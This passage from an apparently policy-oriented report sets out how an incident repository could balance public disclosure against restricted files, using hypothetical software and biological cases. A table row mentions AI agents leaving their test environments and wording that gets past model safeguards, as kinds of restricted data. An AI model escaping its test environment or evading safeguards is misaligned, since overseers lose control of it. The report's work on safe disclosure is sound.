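| Did the developer and the agency act quickly? | The number of days between discovery, report and warning | Public entry |
| Are severity ratings reliable? | Ratings from two independent assessors | Public entry |
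| Why do AI agents leave their test environments? | The agent's logs, without the flaw it used | Restricted file, for approved researchers |
| Does the same wording get past other models' safeguards? | The exact wording | Restricted file, for developers and testers |
| Would an existing treatment still work? | The relevant biological details | Restricted file, for a few named laboratories |

The sample entry for Case A gives only the quarter, but it could add that Developer A reported after two days and that the repository told the software maker on the same day. A legislator could then judge whether the developer or the repository was slow, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

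In Case B, the public entry could explain how the two biologists reached their judgement and how confident they were. An outside specialist couldn't confirm the judgement from this explanation, but might notice a weakness, as Johnson did with type H. The specialist could then request access to run a specific test. Without the explanation, the specialist wouldn't know whether a request was worth making.

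The repository's staff can answer some questions for outsiders without showing them the file. A researcher might ask how many of the 30 hazardous incidents were preceded by an alert from the developer's own monitoring. Staff could check the records and publish the number, unless it was so small that it pointed to a particular company. This takes staff time, and the researcher has to trust the count, so an outside reviewer should check a sample of the answers.

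Researchers often notice a pattern only while reading full accounts of many incidents, and a rule that every applicant must name a specific question would exclude this work. For software incidents like Case A, the repository could let a few approved researchers browse older restricted files on its own computers without a fixed question. The biological answers in Case B are too dangerous for this, so government specialists would have to browse them instead, and they may miss something that a researcher from another field would notice.
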